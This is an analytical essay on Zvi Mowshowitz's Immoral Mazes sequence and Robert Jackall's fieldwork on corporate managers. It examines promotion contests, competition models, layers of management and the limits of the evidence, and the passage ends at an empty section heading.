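# Zvi Mowshowitz's Immoral Mazes sequence: a model of how large organizations lose their purpose

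## Jackall's managers and the puzzle that opens the sequence

*Immoral Mazes* is a series of seventeen blog posts by Zvi Mowshowitz about what happens to large organizations and the people who manage them. He published it on his own blog and on the discussion site LessWrong between December 2019 and early 2020. He argues that organizations with many layers of management come to reward skill at internal politics over the work they exist to do. He calls an organization in that condition an immoral maze, or maze. He calls the work itself and its results the object level. For example, whether an aircraft flies safely is an object-level matter, while how managers present the aircraft to one another is not.

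Mowshowitz has been a professional trader, a game designer and competitor, and a startup founder, according to the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023). He writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, which by then consisted largely of weekly AI news.

Mowshowitz counts about 40,000 words in the main posts of *Immoral Mazes*, a little short of an ordinary business book. After a brief introduction, four posts cover competition in general and three cover life inside a maze. The next two give advice on how to recognize a maze and how to get out of one. Three more discuss causes and the prospects of large organizations, and another three discuss remedies. The last post collects his conclusions and the questions he could not settle.

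### Jackall's fieldwork

Most of the sequence's raw material comes from *Moral Mazes* (1988), a book by the sociologist Robert Jackall. He interviewed managers at every level of two industrial firms and a large public relations agency. In *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), Jackall described the industrial firms as a major textile company and a major chemical company inside a huge conglomerate. He also gathered material in 36 other corporations that eventually refused him full access, and studied the cases of 18 whistleblowers in 13 organizations, some of them governmental. Gabriel Henriques, reviewing *Moral Mazes* in 2012, wrote that the study took eight years.

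Jackall wanted to know managers' "moral rules-in-use", the rules that in practice determine how they behave at work, rather than what they ought to do. In *Lawyers in the Moral Maze*, the law professor Mark Sargent (2004) valued the book because Jackall treated morality as a social fact that can be investigated, while most writing on business ethics stays abstract.

Jackall found that managers experience authority as a personal tie. When they describe their jobs to an outsider, they nearly always name their boss before describing their duties. Jackall compares the loyalty a subordinate owes his boss to feudal fealty. The subordinate must keep the boss informed, never contradict him in public or go over his head, and never commit him to promises the boss cannot keep. In return, the boss shields the subordinate from the consequences of mistakes, up to a point that nobody defines, and may bring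 him along when he is promoted.

Events at the chemical company show how much depended on such ties. A new chief executive took over the parent conglomerate in 1979 and put a man whom Jackall calls Smith in charge of chemicals. Smith gave nearly every important position to former associates. The managers below him regarded this as a fact of life and thought a different appointment at the top would have produced quite different winners. Smith then promised too much profit just as the economy entered a recession. His company was heading for only 60 percent of its target, even with some creative accounting. He kept his job and fired a few general managers, all from one old division.

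Jackall also asked the managers he interviewed about an accountant he calls Brady. Brady had discovered that his chief executive was manipulating the company's figures, and had refused to let the matter drop. The managers saw no moral question in this. They thought Brady had gone around his boss and raised something the boss wanted covered up, when he could have told himself it was somebody else's problem. Elsewhere in *Moral Mazes*, Jackall records that managers regarded juggling inventory values and misdating invoices as part of the job, in a setting where a person's fate depends on how their performance is interpreted.

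When a project succeeds, the highest-ranking person involved usually takes the credit and shares it as he sees fit, but blame for a failure tends to fall on middle managers, who, as Henriques notes, are the ones who know the details. Superiors keep their instructions vague partly for this reason. One executive told Jackall that a boss who specifies the steps becomes invested in them and loses the right to reprimand the subordinate if they do not work. Vague orders also help the boss avoid learning things he would rather not know.

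In an interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006), Jackall said that the big corporation has no tracking system for credit or blame, "none whatsoever". Managers who are promoted quickly enough therefore escape blame for their mistakes. A company lawyer told Jackall that a phrase in a contract the lawyer negotiated might one day do the firm serious harm, but by then he would have moved on, and whoever held his old job would have to deal with it.

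This affects how far ahead managers look. "Our horizon is today's lunch," one of them told Jackall. Both industrial firms rewarded return on assets, which is profit divided by the assets used to earn it. Suppose a plant earns $10 million on assets of $100 million, a return of 10 percent. If its manager lets the equipment run down to a book value of $80 million without replacing any of it, the same profit becomes a return of 12.5 percent, and the money he saves on maintenance also raises the profit. Managers called this "starving" a plant if it was brief and "milking" it if it went on for long. The manager's successor then has to spend heavily and looks worse by comparison.

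Sometimes the cost came sooner. One plant in the conglomerate produced a useful by-product at no cost, but the accounting system treated stored by-products as inventory, which counted against managers at the end of the year, so they threw the material away. Two months later a shortage tripled its price, and they had to buy it from competitors.

### What three firms can show

Fieldwork of this kind is good for discovering how something works. Few managers would have written on a questionnaire what they told Jackall behind closed doors, and he learned even from being refused access. Managers advised him to remove the words "ethics" and "values" from his research proposal. He finally got into the textile firm because one executive vouched for him to another, and as far as he knew, nobody else there read the proposal.

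The book is much weaker evidence of how common the pattern is. Jackall studied the firms that let him in, and we can't tell from his book whether the 36 that refused were better or worse. He had no comparison group of small companies, or of large ones with few layers of management, so he could not separate the effects of hierarchy from those of the industry or the decade. His main firms were American, their managers were almost all men, and part of the work coincided with a recession. His whistleblower cases begin with a conflict, so they are a poor guide to ordinary work. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1988) fairly judged the book "longer on depth than breadth", but also called its picture distorted without offering evidence from other firms.

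Jackall himself thought his findings applied more widely, and wrote in *Moral Mazes* that managers' experiences resonate with those of people in universities, medicine, science and politics. He was more careful with Laroche, saying that he had done no extensive fieldwork in newly decentralized organizations. He considered it a question for research whether personal ties mattered as much there, though conversations had led him to suspect that they might matter even more. By 2009 he was using the same ideas to explain the financial crisis and the failings of university presidents and big-city mayors. These broader claims may be right, but interviews in three firms do not establish them.

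Mowshowitz takes Jackall's description as accurate. He spent months on the book and published 168 quotations from it before the series began. He has worked in places he considers mazes, but admits in the closing post that he has no experience of the more extreme ones. He relies on Jackall and other people's accounts for those.

Mowshowitz's main addition to Jackall's account is a causal model. Jackall explained managers' conduct by the rewards bureaucracies offer and the readiness of ambitious people to adapt to them. Mowshowitz tries to explain why the rewards take that form and why nobody corrects them. He looks to competition among managers, which favors those who sacrifice the most for advancement, and these managers then promote others like themselves.

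He also claims that the condition gets worse, both within an organization as it ages and across society as a whole. Jackall had already written in 2009 that "organized irresponsibility" had migrated through American society, but he offered examples of the spread without explaining what caused it.

Mowshowitz's moral verdict is also harsher than Jackall's. Jackall's title refers both to the labyrinth of a large bureaucracy and to the quandaries it places people in. Mowshowitz changed "moral" to "immoral" because he thinks that people in a maze oppose morality for its own sake and treat immorality as a virtue. One early reader objected that the new name lost the original sense that morality itself had become hard to navigate. Mowshowitz conceded that the name was not ideal but kept it. Jackall's interviews better support the weaker reading, because the managers who judged Brady had set ordinary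 morality aside at work, which is not the same as opposing it.

### Moloch and the missing disasters

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* begins the series with a discussion of "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander borrows the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses it for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice what they value, though all would be better off if nobody did. He gives fourteen examples.

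One of them concerns a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month and stops a farm's pollution. If every owner installs one, each farm earns $700 a month. A long reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil repeats these numbers.

If *k* of the other farms run without filters, an owner earns 700 − *k* dollars with a filter and 999 − *k* without one. Disconnecting his filter therefore gains him $299 whatever the others do, and costs the other 999 farms $1 each. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all disconnect their filters, each farm's profit falls from $700 back to zero. A pact to use filters does not help unless someone can enforce it, because each owner earns the most when he breaks it and all the others keep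 it.

In another scenario, nobody needs to calculate. Rats on an island breed until the land can feed no more of them. From then on, rats that put all their effort into competing and consuming win out over the others, and eventually only they are left.

Alexander draws a general rule from such cases. A process that maximizes one thing will take resources away from anything it is indifferent to, and the stronger the pressure to maximize, the less of that other thing survives. He gives four reasons why a good deal has survived so far. Humanity has spare resources for now, cruelty is sometimes less productive than decency, competitors often compete to supply things that people want, and people can coordinate, by agreement or by force. He expects the first three to fail as technology improves, leaving coordination as the only lasting defense.

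Mowshowitz accepts much of this logic but rejects the gloomy conclusions people draw from it about the present. Alexander had imagined coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yields and sickens their customers, and assumed they would use it. Mowshowitz answers that poison does not keep turning up in the coffee. To the fish farm example, he replies that most communities get most people to contribute. He adds that people in most Malthusian conditions, where population presses on the food supply as it does for the rats, still have lives outside work, that many employers pay more than the minimum wage, and that most military budgets stay at a tolerable share of the economy. He gives up on the United States Congress and admits that his answer on education is something of a cop-out.

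This survey is thin, with about a sentence per scenario and no data. It is enough to answer anyone who believes that competition has already consumed everything of value, but it doesn't address Alexander's claim about the long run, which Mowshowitz largely grants. He makes an explicit exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and any other very strong optimizer, against which he expects the usual protections to fail.

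In the same post, Mowshowitz claims that people who give up everything they value to compete seldom do so because it is more efficient. He writes that they do it so that others will notice the sacrifice and reward it, and he calls the people who give such rewards Moloch's Army. He acknowledges that he has not justified the claim and promises to return to it, but in the closing post he reports that he still cannot write the explanation. The competitive model does not depend on this claim, but his verdict that mazes are hostile to morality for its own sake depends heavily on it.

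Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander leaves a puzzle. If each competitor gains by sacrificing a little more, and somebody is always willing to, good things should be disappearing, yet in most respects people live better than they ever have. Alexander had also named the opposing force. He called it Elua, a god of art, love and "all soft and fragile things", and remarked that no one knows how Elua is still around. Mowshowitz ends the post by asking how Elua survives.

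The reply on Nintil had already offered part of an answer. People are not wholly selfish, and most real dilemmas repeat, so people who expect to deal with each other again have reason to cooperate. Even the rats could divide the island into plots and limit their numbers on each, if their neighbors respected the boundaries.

Mowshowitz gives his own, broader answer in the closing post. Competition is never perfect, and nobody optimizes completely for a fixed set of measures. People need and demand slack, his term for spare time, money or freedom, or more exactly for the absence of binding constraints on what one does. They keep coordinating even where in theory they should not. They can leave for places where conditions are better. Things that get bad enough eventually die and are replaced by better ones, so each organization may decay while the world as a whole improves.

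In the fish farm example, a small penalty can be enough to save the lake. The lake is ruined only if the owners care about nothing except profit and cannot influence one another. An owner will keep his filter on if his neighbors can make his life worse by more than $299 a month for turning it off, through a fine, a lost customer or plain unpleasantness.

Mowshowitz does not say how much each of these protections contributes, and a list this long could fit almost any mix of good and bad outcomes. His answer becomes more informative when he identifies a place where the protections are missing, the middle of a large corporation. Many managers of similar ability compete there for a few promotions and find it hard to leave.

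## Competition for promotion and what success is worth

Mowshowitz's account of competition among managers starts from perfect competition, a limiting case from economics textbooks. It has many buyers and sellers, identical products, equal production costs, free entry and exit, free transport, full knowledge of the market and no restrictions on trade. A seller who charges more than his rivals loses all his customers, so the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

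Economic profit then falls to zero. Economic profit is what a business earns beyond what its owner could have made from the next best use of the same money and work. A baker who clears $60,000 a year and could earn the same doing something else makes no economic profit, though he still has an income.

In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz applies Alexander's rule about maximizing one thing to a perfectly competitive market, and claims that the competition destroys all value except whatever the sellers compete on. For example, a seller who spends money on a repair that won't pay off for ten years falls behind rivals who skip it.

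Mowshowitz calls the claim "mathematically true", but it needs more assumptions than he states. Several readers objected that workers still earn wages and buyers still get low prices when economic profit is zero. Mowshowitz replied that he had meant economic profit, and he revised the post. His bleakest prediction, that wages fall to bare subsistence, assumes a world where every market is perfectly competitive and labor never runs short. One commenter pointed out that this requires people to have more children whenever they have more to spend, but for two centuries people have generally had fewer children as incomes rose.

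### Markets that leave room for other things

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Imperfect Competition* (2019) uses farmers' markets as its main example of imperfect competition. Mowshowitz had already written about them when he searched online for an example of perfect competition and the top result was a farmers' market. The stallholders he describes are poor at maximizing profit, and their customers like that about them. A farmer who loves plum tomatoes grows them even if another crop would pay better. He can do so because his produce differs from his neighbor's, his regular customers trust him and nobody can fire him.

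Supermarkets come closer to textbook competition, but not very close. Mowshowitz found identical packages of Kerrygold butter for $3.19 in one Manhattan store, $3.79 a block away and about $4.49 in a third store nearby. Shoppers choose a store for its location and its whole range of goods, so few of them will walk to another one for cheaper butter. Even car salesmen, whom he treats as the standard example of unscrupulous sellers, vary widely in how far they will go to make a sale. Most save their hardest selling for when they are about to miss a monthly target, because they find it unpleasant and it loses them future business.

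Brendan Long, a commenter on the post, objected that Mowshowitz had listed inefficiencies as if they were good things. Mowshowitz agreed that each of them normally makes a market less efficient, but argued that some valuable things can exist only where competition leaves room for them. The tomatoes are a fair example of this, but we cannot tell from his examples how much inefficiency is worth having, and a shopper who pays $4.49 for the butter may get nothing for the extra $1.30.

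Competition can also be worse for sellers than the textbook case. Mowshowitz calls it super-perfect when most of the conditions of perfect competition hold but sellers cannot enter and leave freely. They keep producing at a loss because stopping would cost them even more. In *Perfect Competition*, he cites ride-hailing companies, airlines at some periods and the dollar auction, a game in which the two highest bidders for a dollar both have to pay their bids. A player who has bid 95 cents loses all of it if he stops after a rival bids a dollar. He loses only 5 cents if he bids $1.05 and wins, so he has a reason to continue, and his rival then has the same reason to bid again.

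People enter such contests because they expect to benefit later. When too many people enter for this reason, most of them turn out to be wrong, and by then they have already made the sacrifices needed to enter.

### The protections that managers lack

Three posts after *Imperfect Competition*, Mowshowitz revisits the features that protect the stallholders and argues that middle managers have none of them. In this comparison, the managers are the sellers, and their bosses and colleagues are the buyers.

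| Protection | At the farmers' market | Among middle managers, according to Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| No boss | Nobody can fire a farmer for putting quality ahead of profit. | Everyone has a boss, who judges by simple measures and impressions. |
| Personal stake in results | Owners stay for years and live with their decisions. | Nobody keeps track of who caused what, and the company is too large to give every manager a meaningful stake. |
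| Products differ | Cider varies with the batch and the season. | Managers treat one another as interchangeable and punish anyone who stands out. |
| Reputation and experience | Customers learn whom to trust. | Reputation means black marks, career momentum and allies. Specialized experience can count against a person. |
| Information is costly | Buyers have to look around and taste, and farmers guess at prices. | Bosses and colleagues know the market for promotions thoroughly. |
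| Skills differ | A superb cheesemaker can be a poor salesman. | Past a certain level, managers assume that everyone is equally able except at politics. |
| Hidden qualities matter | Buyers worry about the unknown effects of industrial methods on their health. | Hidden problems come to light after the manager responsible has moved on. |
| Costs differ | Each farm has its own land, tools and skills. | All the survivors have already made the same sacrifices. |
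| Economies of scale | A farm that is too small cannot cover the cost of coming to market. | Each manager is only one person. |
| Sellers' preferences | Farmers grow what they like to grow. | A preference that visibly affects a manager's decisions ends his rise. |
| Location | Nearby farms save on transport. | A manager who refuses to relocate looks uncommitted. |
| Buyers care about sellers | Some customers pay extra to support a local farmer. | Making a sacrifice for a subordinate looks weak. |

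Most of this depends on managers treating one another as interchangeable. Mowshowitz is certain that large differences in ability persist at every level, but he argues that talent cannot protect a manager if nobody around him believes in it. As evidence, he cites a manager who told Jackall that executives above a certain level hardly differ in ability, and that whoever is in charge therefore picks the people he likes, usually his own people.

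One manager's opinion does not show that whole companies think this way. Several of the twelve missing protections follow from the same belief that everyone is equally able, so they are not twelve separate findings.

### Ten managers and one promotion

A made-up example shows how much it matters whether people can leave. Ten equally able managers compete for one promotion, worth 100 to each. The one who puts in the most effort gets it, and the others get nothing for their effort. Economists call this an all-pay auction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, list job promotion as one application of the model and work out how rational contestants behave.

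The managers can't all settle on the same fixed amount of effort. If all ten spent 10, for example, one could win by spending 11. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing his own plan, each manager therefore chooses his effort at random. If all ten follow the same plan, the chance that any one manager spends *x* or less is (*x*/100)^(1/9). A manager who spends *x* then beats all nine rivals with probability *x*/100, so his expected winnings are 100 × *x*/100 = *x*, exactly what he spent. On average, the managers spend 10 each, or 100 in total, and make no net gain.

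Now suppose that each manager would lose 20 by leaving the company, perhaps because his contacts are worth less elsewhere. Suppose also that anyone who stays must put in 20 of effort just to keep his place, on top of any effort to win the promotion. He loses 20 either way, so he may as well stay, and the contest proceeds as before. Each manager now puts in 30 on average, and together they put in 300 for a promotion worth 100. The company can't get more out of them than that, because if it demanded a minimum above 20, some of them would do better to leave.

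If managers could leave without loss, the same demand would drive them out until the rest could expect to break even. Crowding is also worse when leaving means a loss. In the simple contest, fifty managers would still spend only 100 between them, but with the compulsory 20 each they would spend 1,100.

This result depends on the effort being compulsory. Otherwise, a manager could stay, spend nothing and lose nothing, and the total would remain 100 however much he would lose by leaving. But Mowshowitz says many managers can do something close to this. Once they reach a certain level, they can openly give up on promotion, stop being a threat to anyone and keep their jobs while having some life outside work. Jackall also met managers who had accepted that they would rise no further, some because they would not give up their family life or free time.

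Baye and colleagues found that the simple contest has other equilibria, in which only some contestants try. In the most lopsided one, two managers spend 50 each on average and the other eight spend nothing, so the total is still 100. Competition for promotion can therefore be fierce while most managers take no part in it. Mowshowitz's picture of people who must sacrifice everything fits managers who are still competing for promotion much better than it fits middle managers as a whole.

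Favoritism also weakens the contest. Suppose the boss prefers one of the ten and counts each unit of that man's effort as one and a half. Nobody else will spend more than 100, so the favorite can guarantee his promotion by spending 67. He can expect to gain 33, the others still gain nothing on average, and total spending falls to 67. Jackall's companies, where a new chief brought in his former associates, look more like this than like a contest among equals. But managers may have spent just as much beforehand to become the favorite.

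Readers also disputed whether managers lose much by leaving. Mowshowitz answered that they lose their income for a time, along with connections they have built their lives around. He added that they have changed themselves in ways that make leaving painful, and have missed the chance to learn other kinds of work. One critic replied that most of these are not losses from leaving, because past investment is gone whether a manager stays or not, and good friends at the office are part of the job's compensation.

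The critic is right about past investment, but anything that makes life outside the company worse lets the company demand more from the people inside, regardless of what economists call it. Whether a manager is worse off for having joined depends partly on why he stays, since it is a harm if his other skills have declined and a benefit if he likes his colleagues.

Nearly everyone finds it hard to change jobs, so this doesn't set managers apart. Mowshowitz conceded this and gave more weight to how many protections are missing at once. He also agreed with a reader that the difficulty of measuring managers' work matters a great deal.

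### Whether market competition destroys mazes

A commenter on the closing post of the sequence argued that competition has the opposite effect to the one Mowshowitz described. In the commenter's view, companies that compete hard for customers cannot afford managers who spend their days on politics, so mazes should survive only where something protects a company's profits, such as the patents and copyrights of large technology companies. The commenter's counterexample was restaurants, which are seldom mazes even though Mowshowitz had said that competition among them can be super-perfect, because too many people open them for love and then find it expensive to close. The commenter concluded that reducing competition would only increase office politics.

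Mowshowitz replied that he had never proposed less competition between companies and that none of his remedies would reduce it. He was talking about people competing inside an organization that has too few places at the top.

Both can be right. Competing for promotion pushes managers to play politics, but competition from other companies limits how much of it a company can survive. The worst mazes should then be in companies where many managers compete for few promotions and profits are safe.

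Restaurants are a poor test of this because most are small and have hardly any layers of management. The commenter answered that they stay small because those that grow into mazes lose out to competitors. That is possible, but a kitchen also has to be near its customers, which limits its size regardless of politics. A better test would compare large companies that have the same number of management layers but face strong or weak competition. A national restaurant chain would be a good candidate for the group facing strong competition.

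In the closing post, Mowshowitz admits that his posts on competition confused readers more than he had expected. He stands by them but says he would look for a different approach if he were starting again. He had already told Brendan Long that the later posts did not depend on settling their disagreement.

Mowshowitz is right about most of the later argument, which requires only that more managers want promotion than can have it, that their superiors have trouble judging their work, and that some of what wins promotion does nothing for the company. A company becomes a maze when politics wins promotions. Competition alone is not enough, because the 100 that the managers spend in the example could all be useful work, and the company would be getting a bargain. Super-perfect competition matters more for his claim that a career in a maze leaves people worse off, even if they succeed.

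### What the winners get

Mowshowitz considers his most important claim in the sequence to be that no salary could make a career in an immoral maze worthwhile. In *What is Success in an Immoral Maze?*, he applies this even to people who reach the top, writing, "If you end up CEO, you still lose."

Mowshowitz begins by arguing that most people who try to climb will fail, after making the same sacrifices as those who succeed. They then have to take orders from the people who beat them, in a hierarchy they have learned to care about. Most fail because organizations have few senior positions. At the textile company Jackall studied, a manager at grade 20 out of 29 was already in the top 12 percent. The other 88 percent are not necessarily miserable, since some never wanted to go higher and others may be satisfied with one or two promotions.

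In the competition model, winners come out ahead on average, contrary to the claim that they lose too. In the simple contest with ten managers, the winner spends about 53 on average and ends up 47 ahead, while each loser is about 5 behind. With the compulsory 20, the winner is still 27 ahead and each loser is about 25 behind. Contestants do badly on average because most of them lose.

The model gives some support to the claim that a company could not pay people enough. If the promotion is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the managers in the simple contest together spend 1,000 competing for it and still gain nothing on average. But this applies only to the prize, since a raise for all ten managers, promoted or not, would leave each of them better off.

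Mowshowitz claims that even the people who win promotion end up worse off, so he has to argue that the prize is worth much less than it seems. He says that beyond a certain point, money buys little except a place in further contests for status, and that no amount of it makes up for the hours the job continues to take. He gives no figure for that point. He also quotes Jackall's list of what managers hope to gain, which includes money, power, recognition and the freedom to define their own work. That freedom is a form of slack, which Mowshowitz values highly elsewhere, and he does not show that people at the top fail to get it.

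A rich executive could also retire early or give the money away. Mowshowitz thinks this very unlikely, because by then the executive will have changed himself to fit the job and will no longer want what he set out to get. His view of what the money is worth therefore depends partly on his view of how people change. One reader suggested joining for only a few years, to learn and save, and planning the exit from the first day. This could work for someone who leaves before the job changes him, but Mowshowitz warns that people are bad at noticing when that happens.

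Changed values also make it harder to say what counts as losing. An executive who has come to want power, and has it, may be doing well by his own standards. Mowshowitz judges him by the standards he had at the start. This makes sense as advice to someone deciding whether to begin, who still has those standards and can ask whether he wants to lose them, but it does not show that the executive is unhappy.

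Whether he is unhappy is a factual question, and Mowshowitz offers little evidence on it. When a reader asked why he believed that people who leave mazes often cannot move into useful work, he cited people he knew and his own experience. He added that the sequence contained no studies and that he did not know how anyone would do one.

Other readers described managers who seemed to have fulfilling lives. In the closing post, Mowshowitz gives reasons to discount reports from his readers. People who dislike mazes are more likely to read him, those who disagree are more likely to comment, and many people do not see a maze while they are in it. He came to think much worse of several of his own jobs in the months after he left them. These cautions are reasonable, but they also apply to his evidence, because his friends who quit are not a random sample of managers.

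A study would be easier to design than Mowshowitz suggests. Researchers could compare people who narrowly won a promotion with the rivals who narrowly missed it, looking at their health, marriages and free time several years later. This would show the effect of winning. To find out whether the whole career was worth it, they would also need a third group of similar people who never joined such a company. Asking the winners whether they are happy would not be enough because, by his account, they have learned to want what they got.

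## Middle managers: how promotion selects them and displaces the organization's purpose

Mowshowitz argues that politics can win promotions in the middle of a large hierarchy because superiors can't easily tell what a manager there has contributed. They can count a salesman's orders, but they have no such figure for a middle manager, who has managers both above and below him. His unit's results also depend on his staff, the market and what his predecessor left behind.

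Mowshowitz sets out how organizations become mazes in a list of 37 short claims, the first ten of which mostly concern managers. He starts by observing that people who put their own advancement first tend to rise further and faster than others. They also look for allies, and the most useful are those likely to have power later, usually other people who put advancement first. These people reward conduct that suits them and punish conduct that doesn't, often without explicitly agreeing to do so.

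As these managers gain influence, performance becomes even harder to assess. Mowshowitz claims that they destroy information and records, as well as the belief that some managers do the job better than others. Superiors who can't compare results judge managers by loyalty, visible sacrifice and political skill instead, so the more political an organization already is, the more it rewards politics.

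Promotion alone can change who is in charge, even if nobody's character changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 percent of junior managers are careerists, who put advancement first, and that each is twice as likely to be promoted as a non-careerist. The ratio of careerists to others starts at 1:9 and doubles with each round of promotion, so the careerists' share rises to 18 percent after one round, 31 percent after two, 47 percent after three and 64 percent after four.

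The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage, which Mowshowitz does not estimate. If careerists are only 1.2 times as likely to win promotion, their share after four rounds is 19 percent. But his claims about alliances imply that the advantage grows as careerists take over the posts that decide promotions. If it rises from 2 in the first round to 3, 4 and 5 in the next three, their share reaches 93 percent.

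One commenter objected that managers who are good at producing results gain from honest assessment and so should resist all this, and that Mowshowitz had not explained why careerists would crowd them out. One possible answer is that honest assessment, like the filters at the fish farm, burdens the person who provides it and benefits others too. A manager who insists on proper records loses time and makes enemies, while all his capable colleagues share the benefit, whereas a careerist who does an ally a favor can expect one in return.

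The objection still holds where someone outside the contest does the measuring, as customers do when they choose whom to buy from. Mazes seem to arise only under particular conditions, because careerists would lose most of their advantage if superiors could see who did good work. Mowshowitz worried that readers would reach this conclusion by putting too much weight on the difficulty of assessment.

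### Changing to fit the job

Mowshowitz argues that ambitious managers self-modify, changing their own habits and values until maze behaviors come naturally. They do this rather than merely pretend because people are better at detecting pretense than at keeping it up. Managers prefer allies who help out of habit, since an ally who helps only when it benefits him will leave when it no longer does. Someone who calculates his own interest at every step can therefore do worse than someone who doesn't.

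Mowshowitz says this spreads to life outside the office. In his account, an ambitious manager comes to choose his friends, hobbies, food, politics, house, church, spouse and number of children to help him win, and will drag his family anywhere in the world if the job requires it. Mowshowitz quotes Jackall's finding that higher-level managers commonly spent twelve to fourteen hours a day at the office, and Jackall's remark that they needed to know how to drop friends who fell out of favor. Mowshowitz cites no comparable evidence for his claims about choosing a spouse and the number of children.

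On December 31, 2019, Mowshowitz asked whether big business hates people's families. He answered by applying the rule about maximizing one thing to managers and the culture of their companies. Families take time and attention, so a company that selects for total commitment will work against them even if nobody there wishes them harm.

The commenter Wei Dai asked what "maze behaviors" were, and Mowshowitz conceded that he had not summarized them well. Wei Dai then suggested that the term meant company politics, especially punishing people who try to communicate clearly about ethics or the actual work. Mowshowitz thought this was a central case but too narrow a definition. In the closing post, he wondered whether a definition was the right thing to ask for.

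The definition that best fits Mowshowitz's usage is conduct that helps a person get ahead in a maze and makes the organization more like a maze. This is nearly circular, since a maze is a place that rewards such conduct. Testing his claims would require naming acts that an outsider could recognize, such as altering figures, hiding a problem from a superior or punishing the person who reports it.

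Mowshowitz also believes that self-interest is far from the whole explanation. In the closing post, he describes Moloch's Army as people with a mindset that "instinctively and unselfishly opposes everything of value". He writes that they act without calculation and promote others who share their mindset. He considers them vital to the creation of mazes, but he never managed to write the explanation he had promised.

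Self-modification already explains part of this. A manager who supports his allies out of habit will sometimes do so against his own interests, which can look unselfish. To show hostility to value itself, Mowshowitz would need cases of managers who harmed themselves by damaging useful work and pleased no one who could reward them, but the closing post contains none.

### Why layers matter

Mowshowitz offers seven questions for recognizing a maze before taking a job there: how many levels the hierarchy has, whether people have a personal stake in the results, whether they care about the results for reasons other than money, how they describe their jobs, whether the organization rewards excellence, whether people have slack, and what a newcomer notices by paying attention. He expects the first two to be the most informative.

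Mowshowitz originally wrote that anyone whose bosses care deeply about the outcome is safe. A commenter replied that friends at large non-profits had worked with passionate people and still dealt with plenty of office politics. Mowshowitz agreed that his claim was probably too strong.

Mowshowitz sees little danger in a company with three levels, counting the chief executive and the workers as one level each, but becomes very wary at four. At five, some managers never deal directly with either the chief executive or the workers. Several of his own employers added a level, and he says the company became more like a maze every time, including once when he was running it. But a company that adds a level is usually growing, so the extra people could have caused the change.

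In *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who helped edit the sequence, explains why layers of management might matter. He imagines a company with only a chief executive, who sees whether it makes money, and a widgetmaker, who sees whether the widgets work. A middle manager placed between them talks to both but sees neither result directly. When the company grows enough to need two middle managers, they begin to talk to each other and form their own culture.

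When a company adds a second layer of middle managers, the upper layer learns about the widgets only from the lower one. The upper managers have to judge their subordinates by rough signs of progress, and the subordinates learn to produce those signs. Once there are three layers, managers in the middle one never talk to anyone who deals directly with a real problem. The company now also has a career ladder, and the people who have climbed it tend to promote others like themselves.

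Arnold thinks each generation of staff builds on the habits of the last. People first do things that look valuable, later pretend to do them, and finally treat reports of success as tokens in a game of loyalty and favors. He presents each stage as a separate hypothesis and calls his arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy". He leaves out super-perfect competition because he is less confident in it and does not think the rest of the model depends on it.

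Mowshowitz's anecdotes support his claims about incentives better than his claims about layers of management. One friend's manager at Google recommended a project to her because it would look good for her career. Another friend, at a company of about 500 people, had a manager who distorted his team's figures and sometimes lied. She met regularly with his boss but waited months to raise the problem, and the boss was too busy to act.

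Arnold was building a tool at Spotify to give new employees the right software and permissions when he discovered that another office was building an overlapping one. Each side found reasons to keep its own tool. Both continued for about another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished. Two teams can compete like this in any company, however few layers of management it has.

Arnold was writing partly for organizations that work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thinks most of them can't risk becoming mazes, because nobody is sure what counts as progress and some of the work may also make AI more powerful. He argues that if his Spotify tool had been a project of that kind, the company's culture could have made it hard to stop or even to discuss plainly.

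### How many managers are isolated

A commenter on Mowshowitz's posts proposed a stricter test than Arnold's, in which a manager is isolated only if there are at least two layers of managers above him and two below. If the chief executive counts as the top layer, this requires five layers of managers. The table shows such a company with six people reporting to each manager.

| Layer | People | Deals directly with the chief executive or with workers? | Two layers of managers on each side? |
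|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | Yes | No |
| Second | 6 | Yes | No |
| Third | 36 | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 216 | No | No |
| Fifth | 1,296 | Yes | No |
| Workers | 7,776 | – | – |

Only 36 of the 1,555 managers, about 2 percent, pass the stricter test. A looser test, which requires only that a manager deal directly with neither the chief executive nor the workers, raises the number to 252, or 16 percent. Nearly all the other managers are first-line supervisors, who see the work every day. The model therefore describes a small minority of managers, even in a company of more than 9,000 people.

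Those few can still do a lot of damage, because news from the workers has to pass through them. If every manager passes on nine out of ten pieces of bad news, a piece that has to go through four managers has a 66 percent chance of reaching the chief executive. Real companies may do better, since people also talk across layers. One commenter, who spoke regularly with his manager's manager, doubted that such a person counts as a full two levels above him.

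Mowshowitz at first wrote that the companies Jackall studied had at least 25 levels of management. Commenters pointed out that 25 levels, with only two reports per manager, would require about 33 million employees. Jackall had counted grades, 25 at the chemical company and 29 at the textile company, and one layer of an organization chart can contain several grades. Mowshowitz admitted that he had written too quickly, but maintained that having five or more levels is very different from having one to three.

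At the chemical company, managers regarded grade 13 as the point where careers were made or broken, and it put a man in the top 8.5 percent of management. In the company in the table, someone in the top 8.5 percent would be in the fourth layer, one step above the first-line supervisors. We therefore can't infer from Jackall's grades how isolated his managers were. Commenters on Mowshowitz's posts who knew very large companies described reporting chains of about 7 to 12 people, which is long enough for both kinds of isolation.

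Companies add these layers because they need people to settle trade-offs. A commenter with more than ten years in middle management gave the example of a widget that is easiest to make in blue, sells best in red and would stack better if it were smaller. The people running the machines can't decide between these options, and the chief executive shouldn't have to. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, in *The Fundamental Purpose of Middle Management*, describes the job as passing context down and information up.

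This is a good argument against abolishing middle managers, but not against the claim that politics corrupts their work. If a manager's main job is to pass on information, promoting people who distort it harms the company even more.

### What people in large companies report

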